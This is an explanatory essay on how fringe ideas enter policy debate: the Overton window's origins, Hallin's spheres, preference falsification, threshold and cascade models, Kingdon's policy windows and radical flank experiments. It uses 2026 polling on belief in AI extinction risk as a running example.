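# The Overton Window and Backlash: How Fringe Issues Enter Policy Debate and Why Their Gains Are Hard to Keep

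## What the Overton window is and what a movement can gain

The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that a politician can support at a given time and still expect to win office. Joseph Overton, after whom it is named, developed the idea in the mid-1990s at a free-market think tank in Michigan. Commentators now use the phrase for almost any change in what people can respectably say, and activists on the left and the right talk of "shifting the window" as a goal in itself. In the strict sense, the window shifts when policies enter or leave the range, whether the whole range moves or only widens. Shifts often provoke backlash, meaning organised or widespread resistance that aims to undo a change or prevent a threatened one. Some fringe ideas have entered the mainstream and stayed there, as same-sex marriage has in the United States, while others, such as the prohibition of alcohol,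 became law but did not last. Explaining the difference requires knowing what each movement had gained, and the phrase "the window shifted" is too vague to specify that.

### Overton's idea and Lehman's name for it

The Overton window began as a fundraising aid. Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, whose prospective donors understood why they might give money to a lawmaker but not to a think tank, which has no vote in the legislature. He responded by making a brochure with a slider, as Joseph Lehman, his colleague and later the center's president, explained in On the Media's radio segment *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*. *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, from the center's news site, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes the prototype as a yellow legal pad with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side and a piece of plastic with a hole that showed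 only 30 to 60. Moving the plastic could show 20 to 50 instead. If the numbers were tax rates, a donor who wanted a rate of 20 percent could see that the window had to move before legislators would consider it.

Overton called this the "window of political possibilities". In 1998, the center began teaching the idea to staff from other think tanks. Lehman and his colleagues named it after Overton only after he died in a plane crash in June 2003. Russell (2006), an essay by a former Mackinac intern, was the center's first published account of the idea for a general audience. Most of what anyone knows about Overton's intentions therefore comes from people who worked with him, chiefly Lehman.

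Lehman (2009) gives the fullest short statement of the claim. The possible policies on any issue can be arranged in order from the most government intervention to the least. Overton, a libertarian, labelled the ends "less free" and "more free", and drew the line vertically to avoid confusion with left and right. At any one time, politicians can support a group of neighbouring policies on the line, called the window, without risking re-election. Policies outside it are dangerous to support, whatever their merits. Politicians mostly detect where the window is and stay inside it; they rarely move it. In Lehman's account, society changes first, then politics, then policy. He thinks some "true leaders" can shift the window by themselves, but that they are rare. The Mackinac Center, in its current explanation, calls politicians "more followers than they are leaders".

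Overton's favourite example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, as Russell tells it, a politician there could safely propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but not charter schools (publicly funded and independently run). By the time of Russell's essay, charter schools were well established, and in parts of the state a candidate could run on a universal tuition tax credit. The lower edge of the window had risen too, so that proposing new restrictions on home schooling had become unwise. The lower edge matters a great deal for whether a gain lasts. If the window only widens, opponents can still safely campaign to bring back the old policy, but if both edges move, that policy becomes a liability. Both edges moved on drunk driving, which the Mackinac Center (2025) uses as an example. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, all 50 states now have tough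 penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be extremely unpopular.

### Two later versions

Two other ideas now go by Overton's name. One is a ladder of acceptance, which the conservative commentator Joshua Treviño proposed in 2006. An idea climbs it from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally policy. Overton ordered policies by their content, while Treviño ordered them by how people receive them. A 20 percent tax rate therefore keeps its place on Overton's scale but climbs Treviño's as public support for it grows. The ladder is useful, but its top rung is misleading because it makes enactment look like the highest degree of popularity, when legislatures also pass unpopular laws and can leave popular proposals unenacted for decades.

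The other idea is that extreme demands pull the window toward them. The television host Rachel Maddow explained in 2015 that once somebody has proposed something wild, slightly less wild proposals start to look moderate. A character in Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window* describes the same trick as putting "a false extreme at both ends". Lehman rejects this reading. "It's not a negotiating technique", he told On the Media. Matthew Yglesias, who calls it a mutant strain in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, compares it to a cinema selling an absurdly large soda so that the medium looks sensible. In the Mackinac version, advocates want the policy they argue for and succeed by convincing people that it is good, whereas the mutant version doesn't require convincing anyone. Researchers have run experiments to test whether extreme demands help moderate ones.

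Accounts differ somewhat on what Overton himself advised. In a 2016 essay for The New Republic, Laura Marsh says he recommended that advocates skip minor, incremental changes and argue for the currently unthinkable. She also notes that he never wrote the theory up, so there is no text to check. Her account is closer to Lehman's than it looks, because she describes Overton as wanting the unthinkable idea stated cogently and discussed in an informed way. That is persuasion, which Lehman also says is the purpose of think tanks. They disagree when she concludes that the whole approach amounts to asking for a lot in order to get something.

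### Hallin's spheres

A decade before Overton's slider, the press scholar Daniel Hallin drew a similar map for journalism in *The Uncensored War* (1986), his book on the Vietnam War and the media. It shows a small circle inside a larger one. The press critic Jay Rosen explains the diagram in *Audience Atomization Overcome* (PressThink, 2009). The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, where journalists feel no duty to present opposing views. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and here journalists practise balance. Everything outside the larger circle is the sphere of deviance. Journalists leave those views out of the news or report them as examples of what is unacceptable.

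Hallin's gatekeepers are reporters and editors, while Overton's are voters. Hallin also sorted views and people as well as policies, so his scheme is a better fit for claims such as that AI could kill everyone. And he distinguished ideas that are open to debate from those that are beyond debate, which a window groups together. When an idea enters the sphere of controversy, both the idea and its opponents get a hearing.

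The two maps can place the same idea differently. In 2009 Rosen listed single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everybody, among the views that journalists treated as deviant. Yet the United States already ran such a system for the elderly, and Yglesias points out that Barack Obama and Nancy Pelosi had both argued for single-payer. Rosen argues that political reporters take their idea of consensus from professional Washington and then present it as the country's. Hallin wrote in to say that the mass media had become less centred since the Vietnam era. This is a problem for his diagram, which works best when most people get their news from the same few places.

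### Four kinds of gain

Someone who says the window has shifted may mean that people can now voice an idea without ridicule, that many people agree with it, that people give it priority, or that it has become law or an institution. A movement can achieve one of these without the others.

One sign that a movement has gained voice is that more politicians put their names to its ideas. Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream* (2024), a reprint of a 2019 New York Times article, counts co-sponsors for Senator Bernie Sanders's bills. His Medicare for All bill, a single-payer plan, had no Senate co-sponsors in 2013 and 16 in 2017, plus 125 in the House. Between 2015 and 2017, his bill for free public colleges went from none in the Senate to seven, and his bill to expand Social Security went from none to 17. The article also notes that opponents had started to fight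 Medicare for All in earnest, which people don't bother to do when they think a bill has no chance. But co-sponsoring a bill that will not pass commits a politician to little, so the counts show what had become safe to say among Democrats and not much about what Congress would enact. "Abolish ICE", the call to close the US immigration enforcement agency, is the clearest case of gaining voice alone. The agency still exists, even though nearly every candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination endorsed some kind of reform of it, according to Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window*.

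Ordinary opinion polls measure agreement. Medicare for All had a fair amount of it, with 53 percent of Americans and 37 percent of Republicans saying they would vote for a candidate who supported such a plan. It also had voice, but it did not become law. Agreement can also exist without voice, at least in the press. In the late 1990s, most Americans thought that Bill Clinton should neither resign nor face impeachment, but according to the blogger Atrios, whom Rosen quotes, almost nobody in the mainstream media said so.

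Priority is a matter of salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. Pollsters measure it by making people choose between issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, then the second biggest from the rest. Salience can jump while the balance of opinion barely changes. Lakshya Jain, who runs polling for the magazine The Argument, gives the example of abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it.

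Law is the easiest gain to observe because it leaves a statute, a budget line, an agency or a court ruling. It need not rest on firm agreement. Lehman's example is Prohibition, which its movement could enact but not sustain. COVID-19 restrictions are a more recent case. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman describes forced closures, mask mandates and travel bans that arrived almost overnight, though the public would not have tolerated them weeks earlier. He adds that the public mostly did tolerate them, "at least for a while".

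### The June 2026 poll

The gap between agreement and priority is unusually wide for AI extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The best single illustration is The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. And 25 percent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Those three published figures are enough to fill in the rest by subtraction:

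| Share of voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think extinction from AI likely | about 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | about 4% | about 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 2 percent of voters both think AI will probably end humanity and rank it as a top issue. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect 27 percent of 6 percent, or 1.6 percent of voters, to hold both. Rounding alone could put the actual figure anywhere from 1 to 3 percent, so there is little sign in these numbers that expecting extinction makes a voter more likely to treat AI as a top issue. Most of the voters who did rank AI highly were probably worried about something else.

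The poll measures how voters rank AI against other issues, so it doesn't show that they don't care about it. Respondents could name only two issues, so a voter who puts AI third, behind prices and health care, looks the same as one who never thinks about it. A new issue registers only if it pushes an old one out of a voter's top two.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that people hold this belief lightly because the danger stays theoretical until they see effects in their own lives. Their evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive, but it concerns jobs rather than extinction, and manufacturing had plenty of political sympathy before AI. Alternatively, voters who expect extinction may have seen no candidate offering to do anything about it, so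 the issue didn't help them decide how to vote. The poll cannot separate these explanations. Its fieldwork also came before much of the 2026 surge of attention to extinction risk, so the 6 percent may already be out of date.

### Believing the claim and backing the policy

Strictly speaking, the Overton window applies only to policies, because those are what politicians can enact. A government ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can be inside or outside the window, but the factual claim that AI could kill everyone cannot. People often treat a rise in belief in that claim as though it were a rise in support for the ban.

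Even the level of belief depends heavily on the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), from September, reports a survey in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Both figures are compatible with the 27 percent from June, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in twenty can be very concerned and still not call it likely. Some of the difference may be real change over the summer, but the questions differed as well as the dates, so the polls can't show how much. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is more useful here because it gives figures for the same concern at two dates. Between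 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

Far more people support AI safety policies than believe extinction is likely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October on a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many of these people must have reasons other than expecting to die. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A person can also oppose what companies do without wanting a law against it, or think extinction likely and still reject a ban as unenforceable.

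All such numbers warrant some caution. In *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, Jain (2026) complains that interest groups dominate issue polling, often write slanted questions and sometimes withhold results they dislike. The Argument has an ideologically mixed panel review its wording and publishes everything it asks.

Factual beliefs still matter for policy, because they change which policies a politician can consider. Yglesias gives the case of the US energy bill of late 2020. Senators Lisa Murkowski, Joe Manchin and Jon Tester would not give up on fossil fuel extraction, but because they believed that climate change was real, they were happy to vote for a bill that made some progress on it. Their belief got climate campaigners votes for a weaker policy than the one they preferred. False beliefs can have the same effect. The Mackinac Center's own example is the expectation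 of finding weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which helped build support for the war. A shift in the window is therefore not evidence that the belief behind it is true.

### Objections to the concept

The most serious objection to the Overton window is that it is a metaphor with no measurement attached. Lehman more or less grants this. He calls the exact location of either edge "a judgment call", says that elected officials are the people with a talent for making it, and admits that the concept lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise seem a guess. A worse problem is that no election result could count against the theory. If a candidate endorses something outlandish and wins, one can say that the policy was inside the window all along, or that the candidate is one of the rare leaders who move it. Lehman ran into this problem when On the Media asked him about Donald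 Trump. He replied that he had no idea what Trump did to the window, and that Trump was "not a very clean example", though anyone with a theory of what politicians can safely say ought to have a view on Trump. Claims that the window has shifted could be tested if people agreed beforehand on what evidence to use, such as co-sponsor counts, party platforms, or how candidates who take a position fare against similar candidates who avoid it.

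A second difficulty is that the model places policies on a single scale. Tax rates, Lehman's cleanest example, fall in numerical order, but most issues do not. The center's own education scale places publicly funded vouchers for private schools nearer the "free" end than private schooling with no public money. Vouchers give parents more choice but also increase government spending, which Lehman counts as a form of intervention, so the order depends on which of the two one cares about. Marsh makes a related objection, that Republicans and Democrats each have a window but the nation as a whole has none. A reasonable reply is that if the test is re-election, every electorate has its own window, and a senator who has to win both a primary and a general election must stay within two of them. The parties' windows also sometimes overlap. In one poll that the Times article cites, 45 percent of Republicans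 supported a 70 percent tax on income over $10 million. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea of one Overton window for a whole country, which is how nearly everyone uses the term.

Marsh's charge that Overton merely repackaged bargaining advice applies to the popular version of his idea but largely not to the original. The Center for New Liberalism distinguishes the two, noting that activists who defend an extreme proposal as window-shifting are usually thinking of anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one we hear, so that a $1.5 trillion programme looks cheap next to a $40 trillion one. Yglesias adds that legislators do bargain down from opening bids, but only when the other side already accepts that there is a case for doing something. He calls the original version sensible and "a bit banal".

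Think tanks may not deserve the credit that the Mackinac account was designed to win for them. Marsh told On the Media that it would be absurd to say Overton brought school choice to Michigan by himself, when Betsy DeVos and others there were also pushing for it. She also argues that Trump did not have to change anyone's views in 2016, because a bloc of voters already wanted what he proposed. The internet scholar Clay Shirky went further that year, in remarks that appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*. He said the limit is what politicians will express, not what the public will accept: "The public is hungry for more than politicians are willing to discuss."

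Lehman would disagree, since he thinks the public sets the window's bounds. But the center's website, as the Monitor quoted it, defined the window by what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", and those beliefs can be mistaken. If politicians have misjudged their voters, the window can shift when one of them takes a position thought to be unacceptable and still wins re-election, even if no voter has changed their mind.

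## How a fringe idea becomes safe to say

Politicians misjudge what voters think, and voters misjudge each other too. People who hold a view they think is rare and disreputable usually keep quiet about it, which makes it look even rarer. A fringe idea can therefore have far more supporters than anyone realises, and their support can become public much faster than persuasion alone would allow. Social scientists have several explanations of how this happens, some supported by experiments and others based on case histories.

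### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to say something in public other than what they privately think. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy on some opinions and disapproval to a tax on others. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may shade her stated opinion even before anyone pressures her, in case the public later decides the spill was dangerous and calls her weak on the environment. People can also falsify their preferences without lying outright, by keeping a doubt to themselves or overstating their enthusiasm.

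Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) notes that most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Kuran's best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where many people opposed their governments but thought that others supported them. Hardly anyone foresaw the revolutions of 1989, perhaps because even those who opposed the governments did not know how many others agreed with them.

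When people misstate their views under social pressure, which is called preference falsification, they can inflate a new consensus as easily as they can protect an old one. What people show in public is therefore weak evidence of what they think, whether they are staying silent about a fringe idea or applauding it once it becomes fashionable. The effect can also outlast the pressure. Kuran and Sunstein argue that if nobody voices a doubt for long enough, people who take their opinions from public debate will stop having it.

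### Granovetter's crowd

How fast hidden supporters come forward depends on how many others each needs to see come forward first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number a person's threshold. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike. The model also fits voicing an unpopular opinion well, since a person with threshold 0 speaks up regardless and a person with threshold 30 waits for 30 others. Thresholds reflect job security and temperament as well as conviction, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics.

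Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of participants they need to see before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but everyone else would need to see at least two participants, so nobody would join.

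The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect. Yet Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. If a single outsider joined the instigator in the second crowd, both people with threshold 2 would join as well, making four, and the cascade would run to the end as it did in the first.

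In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when no one new joins. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, few people join. As they spread out, the final number rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The average threshold hasn't changed, but the wider spread supplies enough people with very low thresholds to start the process.

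This makes shifts hard to predict from the usual evidence. Polls mostly measure how many people agree, but the outcome depends on who is willing to speak second or third. If a hundred people would each speak once one other person had, but none will go first, they all stay silent indefinitely. An idea that failed last year may also succeed this year before a nearly identical audience. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 51 percent of them will produce either no participants or just one, even though the population as a whole has a mix of thresholds that can produce a full cascade. The difference between a protest or open letter that took off and a predecessor that didn't may therefore be luck, even when campaigners explain it in other ways.

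The example probably exaggerates how delicate real cascades are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps and therefore more predictable. This is presumably because someone who occasionally speaks up early will bridge a gap that would stop a strictly consistent crowd. The larger weakness is that thresholds are very hard to measure beforehand, and afterwards one can always construct a set that would have produced the outcome. Granovetter's paper uses mathematics and simulation to show what can follow from thresholds, but it does not test whether any particular political shift worked that way.

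### The donation experiments

Bursztyn and colleagues used Donald Trump's 2016 victory to test whether his success made Americans more willing to be seen supporting an anti-immigrant cause. Because ballots are secret but results are public, people learn from a surprising result what their neighbours privately think.

The online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream* describes a first version of the experiment, which the researchers ran in the two weeks before the election. They used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in eight states where a forecasting site put Trump's chance of winning at 100 percent. They offered 428 of them an extra dollar for authorising a $1 donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, at no cost to themselves. To make the group's position plain, the researchers quoted its founder, who wanted a clear "European-American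 majority". They promised half the participants complete anonymity and told the other half that a member of the research team might contact them about their answers. They also told a random half of the participants about the 100 percent forecast. In the week after the election, they repeated the offer to some of the same people without mentioning any forecast.

A larger version of the experiment in 2018 included 1,600 people around Pittsburgh, where Hillary Clinton had won the county and Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. Each participant read one of these two facts. Participants in the public condition were told that a website open to the other respondents would show individual decisions, in wording that suggested names might appear too.

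| What participants knew | Donated in private | Donated in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, before the election, no forecast | 54% | 34% |
| 2016, before the election, told of the forecast | 47% | 46% |
| 2016, after the election | 49% | 48% |
| 2018, told that Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| 2018, told that Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Private donations barely changed in 2018, and the small differences in 2016 could have been due to chance. Public donations rose to the level of private ones. So news of Trump's popularity made people who were already hostile to immigration less inclined to hide it, but the researchers did not detect that it made participants more hostile. It also raised the average guess at how many Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's statement, from 43 percent among those who read about Clinton's win to 50 percent among those who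 read about Trump's.

The 2016 results are statistically borderline, partly because the samples were small. The Pittsburgh result is much firmer, but it only compares the two messages, so it can't show by itself whether the Trump fact removed a stigma or the Clinton fact created one. The 2016 results favour the first explanation, because participants who had heard no forecast were already holding back in public.

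Listeners' reactions changed as well. In a further experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. When the donor had acted publicly in an area that Trump won, only 8 percent of the Democrats gave the donor nothing, compared with 18 to 22 percent in the other conditions. The researchers' explanation is that a public donation in a Trump area might be mere conformity, so it is weaker evidence of the donor's real views.

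Like an election, a published study can make people more willing to express a fringe view in public. *Disguising Prejudice* reports experiments in which people learned of a study claiming that immigrants raise crime rates, then decided whether to donate publicly to an anti-immigrant organisation. They were substantially more likely to donate if observers would know that they had seen the study, because it gave them an excuse. This suggests that think tanks can use reports to make a position respectable for people who already held it, a role that Joseph Lehman's account of persuasion leaves out.

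These are the best experiments on how a stigmatised view becomes safe to express, but they cover only hostility to immigrants and Muslims and involve just a dollar or two. The logic should apply equally to views that the right stigmatises, though that needs to be tested separately. The experiments also measure behaviour only minutes after people receive the news, so they do not show how long people stay more willing to speak openly.

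### Availability cascades

People in the donation experiments expressed opinions they already had. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades is meant to explain how people acquire new ones, particularly about danger. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. A claim they hear often therefore seems more plausible, so more of them repeat it, and others then hear it even more often.

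People repeat the claim partly because they learn from each other. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames says that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have laughed at Ames alone but takes two believers seriously, Douglas follows the three of them, and Entin decides that all his friends can't be wrong. All five now believe the claim, though at most one of them, Ames, had any evidence for it. People also repeat a claim to protect their reputations, because endorsing it makes them look caring or keeps them from looking callous. As some sceptics go quiet, the others hear fewer doubts and begin to wonder what they have missed.

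Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a buried chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. It became national news in 1978. Newspapers reported dioxin levels 250 to 5,000 times above what the federal environmental agency considered safe, and commentators compared the place to Vietnam. Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm went far beyond what the scientific evidence supported. They call people who try to start such cascades availability entrepreneurs, and count Lois Gibbs, who led the residents' campaign, as one. Companies do the same when they publicise extraordinarily large damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein think most availability entrepreneurs more or less believe what they say.

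A cascade can amplify a true warning just as readily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026) makes this point in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, about Jacob Coxon's viral resignation from the AI company Anthropic, and concludes that a warning's reach does not make it more credible than earlier ones that fewer people saw. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They add that the process can also work in reverse, when a general air of calm discourages people from worrying about a serious danger.

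A false claim that people can check for themselves should spread less well than a true one, because a misleading cascade depends on most people having little reliable information of their own. Anyone can find out whether a new bridge sways, but hardly anyone can test whether a buried chemical will cause cancer in 20 years, or whether a future AI system will kill everybody. On questions like these, a cascade of support or ridicule is almost no evidence of whether the warning is true.

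Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's wider approach to public fears. They argue that disputes over regulating risk are partly disputes between cultural outlooks, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. If they are right, some of what looks like people copying each other's errors is people with shared values reaching similar conclusions. Kuran and Sunstein partly allow for this, since they expect a cascade to spread quickly through a group whose members trust each other and stop at its edge. Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives, which fits this pattern but could equally reflect cues from party leaders.

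The evidence for availability cascades is mostly historical. Many laboratory experiments support the availability heuristic, but Kuran and Sunstein illustrate the full cascade with Love Canal, the scare over the chemical Alar on apples, and the crash of TWA Flight 800, all chosen as examples of harmful overreaction. They also suggest that such cascades played a part in McCarthyism, the civil rights movement, feminism and the fall of communism. This list is so broad that almost any rapid change in opinion seems to qualify. A proper test would also have to include campaigns that used the same tactics and failed.

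### Kingdon's three streams

An idea that has become safe to say still needs a moment when government will act on it. The political scientist John Kingdon studied how such moments arise in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He described three streams that flow largely independently of each other:

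- **Problems** are conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about. They learn of them from statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and sudden events.
- **Policies** are proposals that specialists develop and criticise among themselves, often for years before anyone else is interested.
- **Politics** covers the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes of government or of seats in Congress.

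A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to push their proposal. Kingdon used the term for a period of opportunity, unlike the Overton window, which is a range of politically acceptable policies. A policy can stay within that range for decades without ever getting such an opportunity. To use the opportunity, somebody has to join the streams by presenting a ready-made policy as the answer to the current problem when politicians are receptive. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often have a solution before they have a problem to attach it to. Advocates of urban mass transit, for example, first promoted it as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

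Disasters and crises that suddenly draw attention to a problem are called focusing events. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Environmental groups used the spill to press for stricter safeguards, while the oil and shipping companies, as Kuran and Sunstein note, answered that environmentalists had raised false alarms before. Kingdon thought that an event seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself, and that it works best when it confirms something people already suspected or when similar events soon follow.

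Policy windows close quickly because they depend on several separate conditions, all of them temporary. The event drops out of the news, or a sympathetic official leaves. Politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem once they have passed something, however weak, and if a first attempt fails they are reluctant to try again. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal ready, and drafting one takes much longer than the window stays open. This is why Kingdon stressed the years of preparation beforehand.

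Kingdon's evidence comes from interviews and case histories. Experiments were probably impossible, because researchers can't control when or where events such as oil spills occur. This means that analysts usually identify a policy window after a law has passed. His account is more useful as a list of what a movement needs than as a forecast of when it will succeed.

### Why fast shifts are fragile

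*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show a drawback of speed. The model keeps the learning half of Kuran and Sunstein's account and leaves out reputation. People in a line decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each has a private hint that is right 75 percent of the time, and each can see what the people ahead decided but not their hints.

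The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both accept the claim. The third person can infer that the first had a favourable hint and that the second probably did. Even if her own hint is unfavourable, the evidence for the claim is stronger, so she accepts. Others therefore can't infer her hint from her decision. The fourth person is in the same position as she was and also accepts, as does everyone after him. A million people can end up agreeing because of the first two people's choices, even if the second person chose by tossing a coin.

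With hints of this quality, the line settles on the right answer about 81 percent of the time, hardly better than the 75 percent each person could manage alone. But a wrong answer is easy to disturb. Suppose a public report arrives that is unfavourable to the claim and slightly less reliable than one person's hint. If the next person's own hint is also unfavourable, the two together roughly cancel the evidence that started the cascade, so she goes back to using her own judgement. The agreement of the other million adds no evidence against the report, because they were copying. The line may settle on the same answer again, or it may switch.

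Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of a New Mexico village where a new hybrid corn spread quickly and was then almost entirely abandoned. None of the 84 growers planted it in 1945. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and by 1947, 60 percent had adopted it. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Eating it gave them stronger evidence than the model requires for a reversal.

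When people go along with a view because they fear disapproval, each new adherent adds to the pressure, so the consensus gets stronger as it grows. New facts about the issue may do little to weaken it, though they can undermine a consensus that formed because people copied one another. A consensus based on fear can collapse when people learn that many others privately disagree, for example from the result of an election held by secret ballot.

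Experiments support the copying part of the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews laboratory tests and a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own information. In another experiment, listeners could see which songs others in their group had downloaded, and quite different songs became popular in different groups. None of these experiments concerned political opinions, where people have loyalties to defend and seldom face consequences for being wrong.

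The prediction of fragility also depends on people knowing how little evidence is behind the crowd's opinion. Someone who mistakes a million copied opinions for a million independent ones will be much harder to persuade. The basic model also excludes the exchange of reasons, but in politics people share their reasons as well as watch each other's choices. If everyone in the line could see the earlier hints, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually get the answer right. The model therefore fits shares, signatures and endorsements better than it fits long arguments.

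Even a little public evidence helps. In the 1992 paper's calculations, an average of ten public signals over 1,000 decisions raises from 81 to 98 percent the chance that the line has settled on the right answer by the end. So a movement whose warning is true has good reason to keep producing evidence after it has won people over, because a week of bad news can undo agreement that rests on copying.

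## Whether extreme demands help or hurt moderate ones

In the popular version of the Overton window, an extreme proposal makes a milder one look sensible, so moderates should welcome people who make extreme proposals. Social scientists study whether extreme proposals help moderates under the name "radical flank effect". A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates. The effect is positive if the flank's presence raises support for the moderates and negative if it lowers that support.

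Extreme demands and extreme tactics often go together, but a group can use one without the other. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked roads to demand a fairly ordinary policy, that the government issue no new licences for North Sea oil and gas. People who want governments to ban superintelligence make a much larger demand, mostly through books, petitions and meetings with legislators. The popular argument is about demands, but most research on radical flanks is about tactics or doesn't separate the two.

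The argument that extreme demands help moderate ones works only if people judge the moderate proposal by comparison with the extreme one. People must also see that the two proposals come from different groups, or the moderates will share the radicals' reputation. And the moderates must gain more than the movement loses because the public dislikes the radicals.

### Judging by contrast

People seem to judge political positions by comparison. Gábor Simonovits argued in *Centrist by Comparison* (2017) that voters place a position nearer the centre when they can also see a more extreme one on the same side. But someone can see a proposal as more centrist than before and still not want it.

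*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) offers the best test of whether contrast with a more extreme group increases support for a moderate one. It reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about an activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment (1,656 participants), the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then rated their support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale.

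| What the other group did and wanted | Average support for the moderate group |
| --- | --- |
| Peaceful tactics, phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 |
| Peaceful tactics, phase-out within a year | 70.2 |
| Violent tactics, phase-out over 15 years | 73.5 |
| Violent tactics, phase-out within a year | 72.8 |

Violent tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points on average. Extreme demands made no detectable difference, and the 1.8-point gap between the two peaceful groups could easily be due to chance. The other experiment, on animal rights, had similar results, except that a radical demand made people identify somewhat more with the moderates. In both experiments, radical tactics increased support for the moderates by only about a seventh of a standard deviation. The group that became more radical lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment,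 it lost between one and two points on a seven-point scale, while the moderates gained a quarter of a point.

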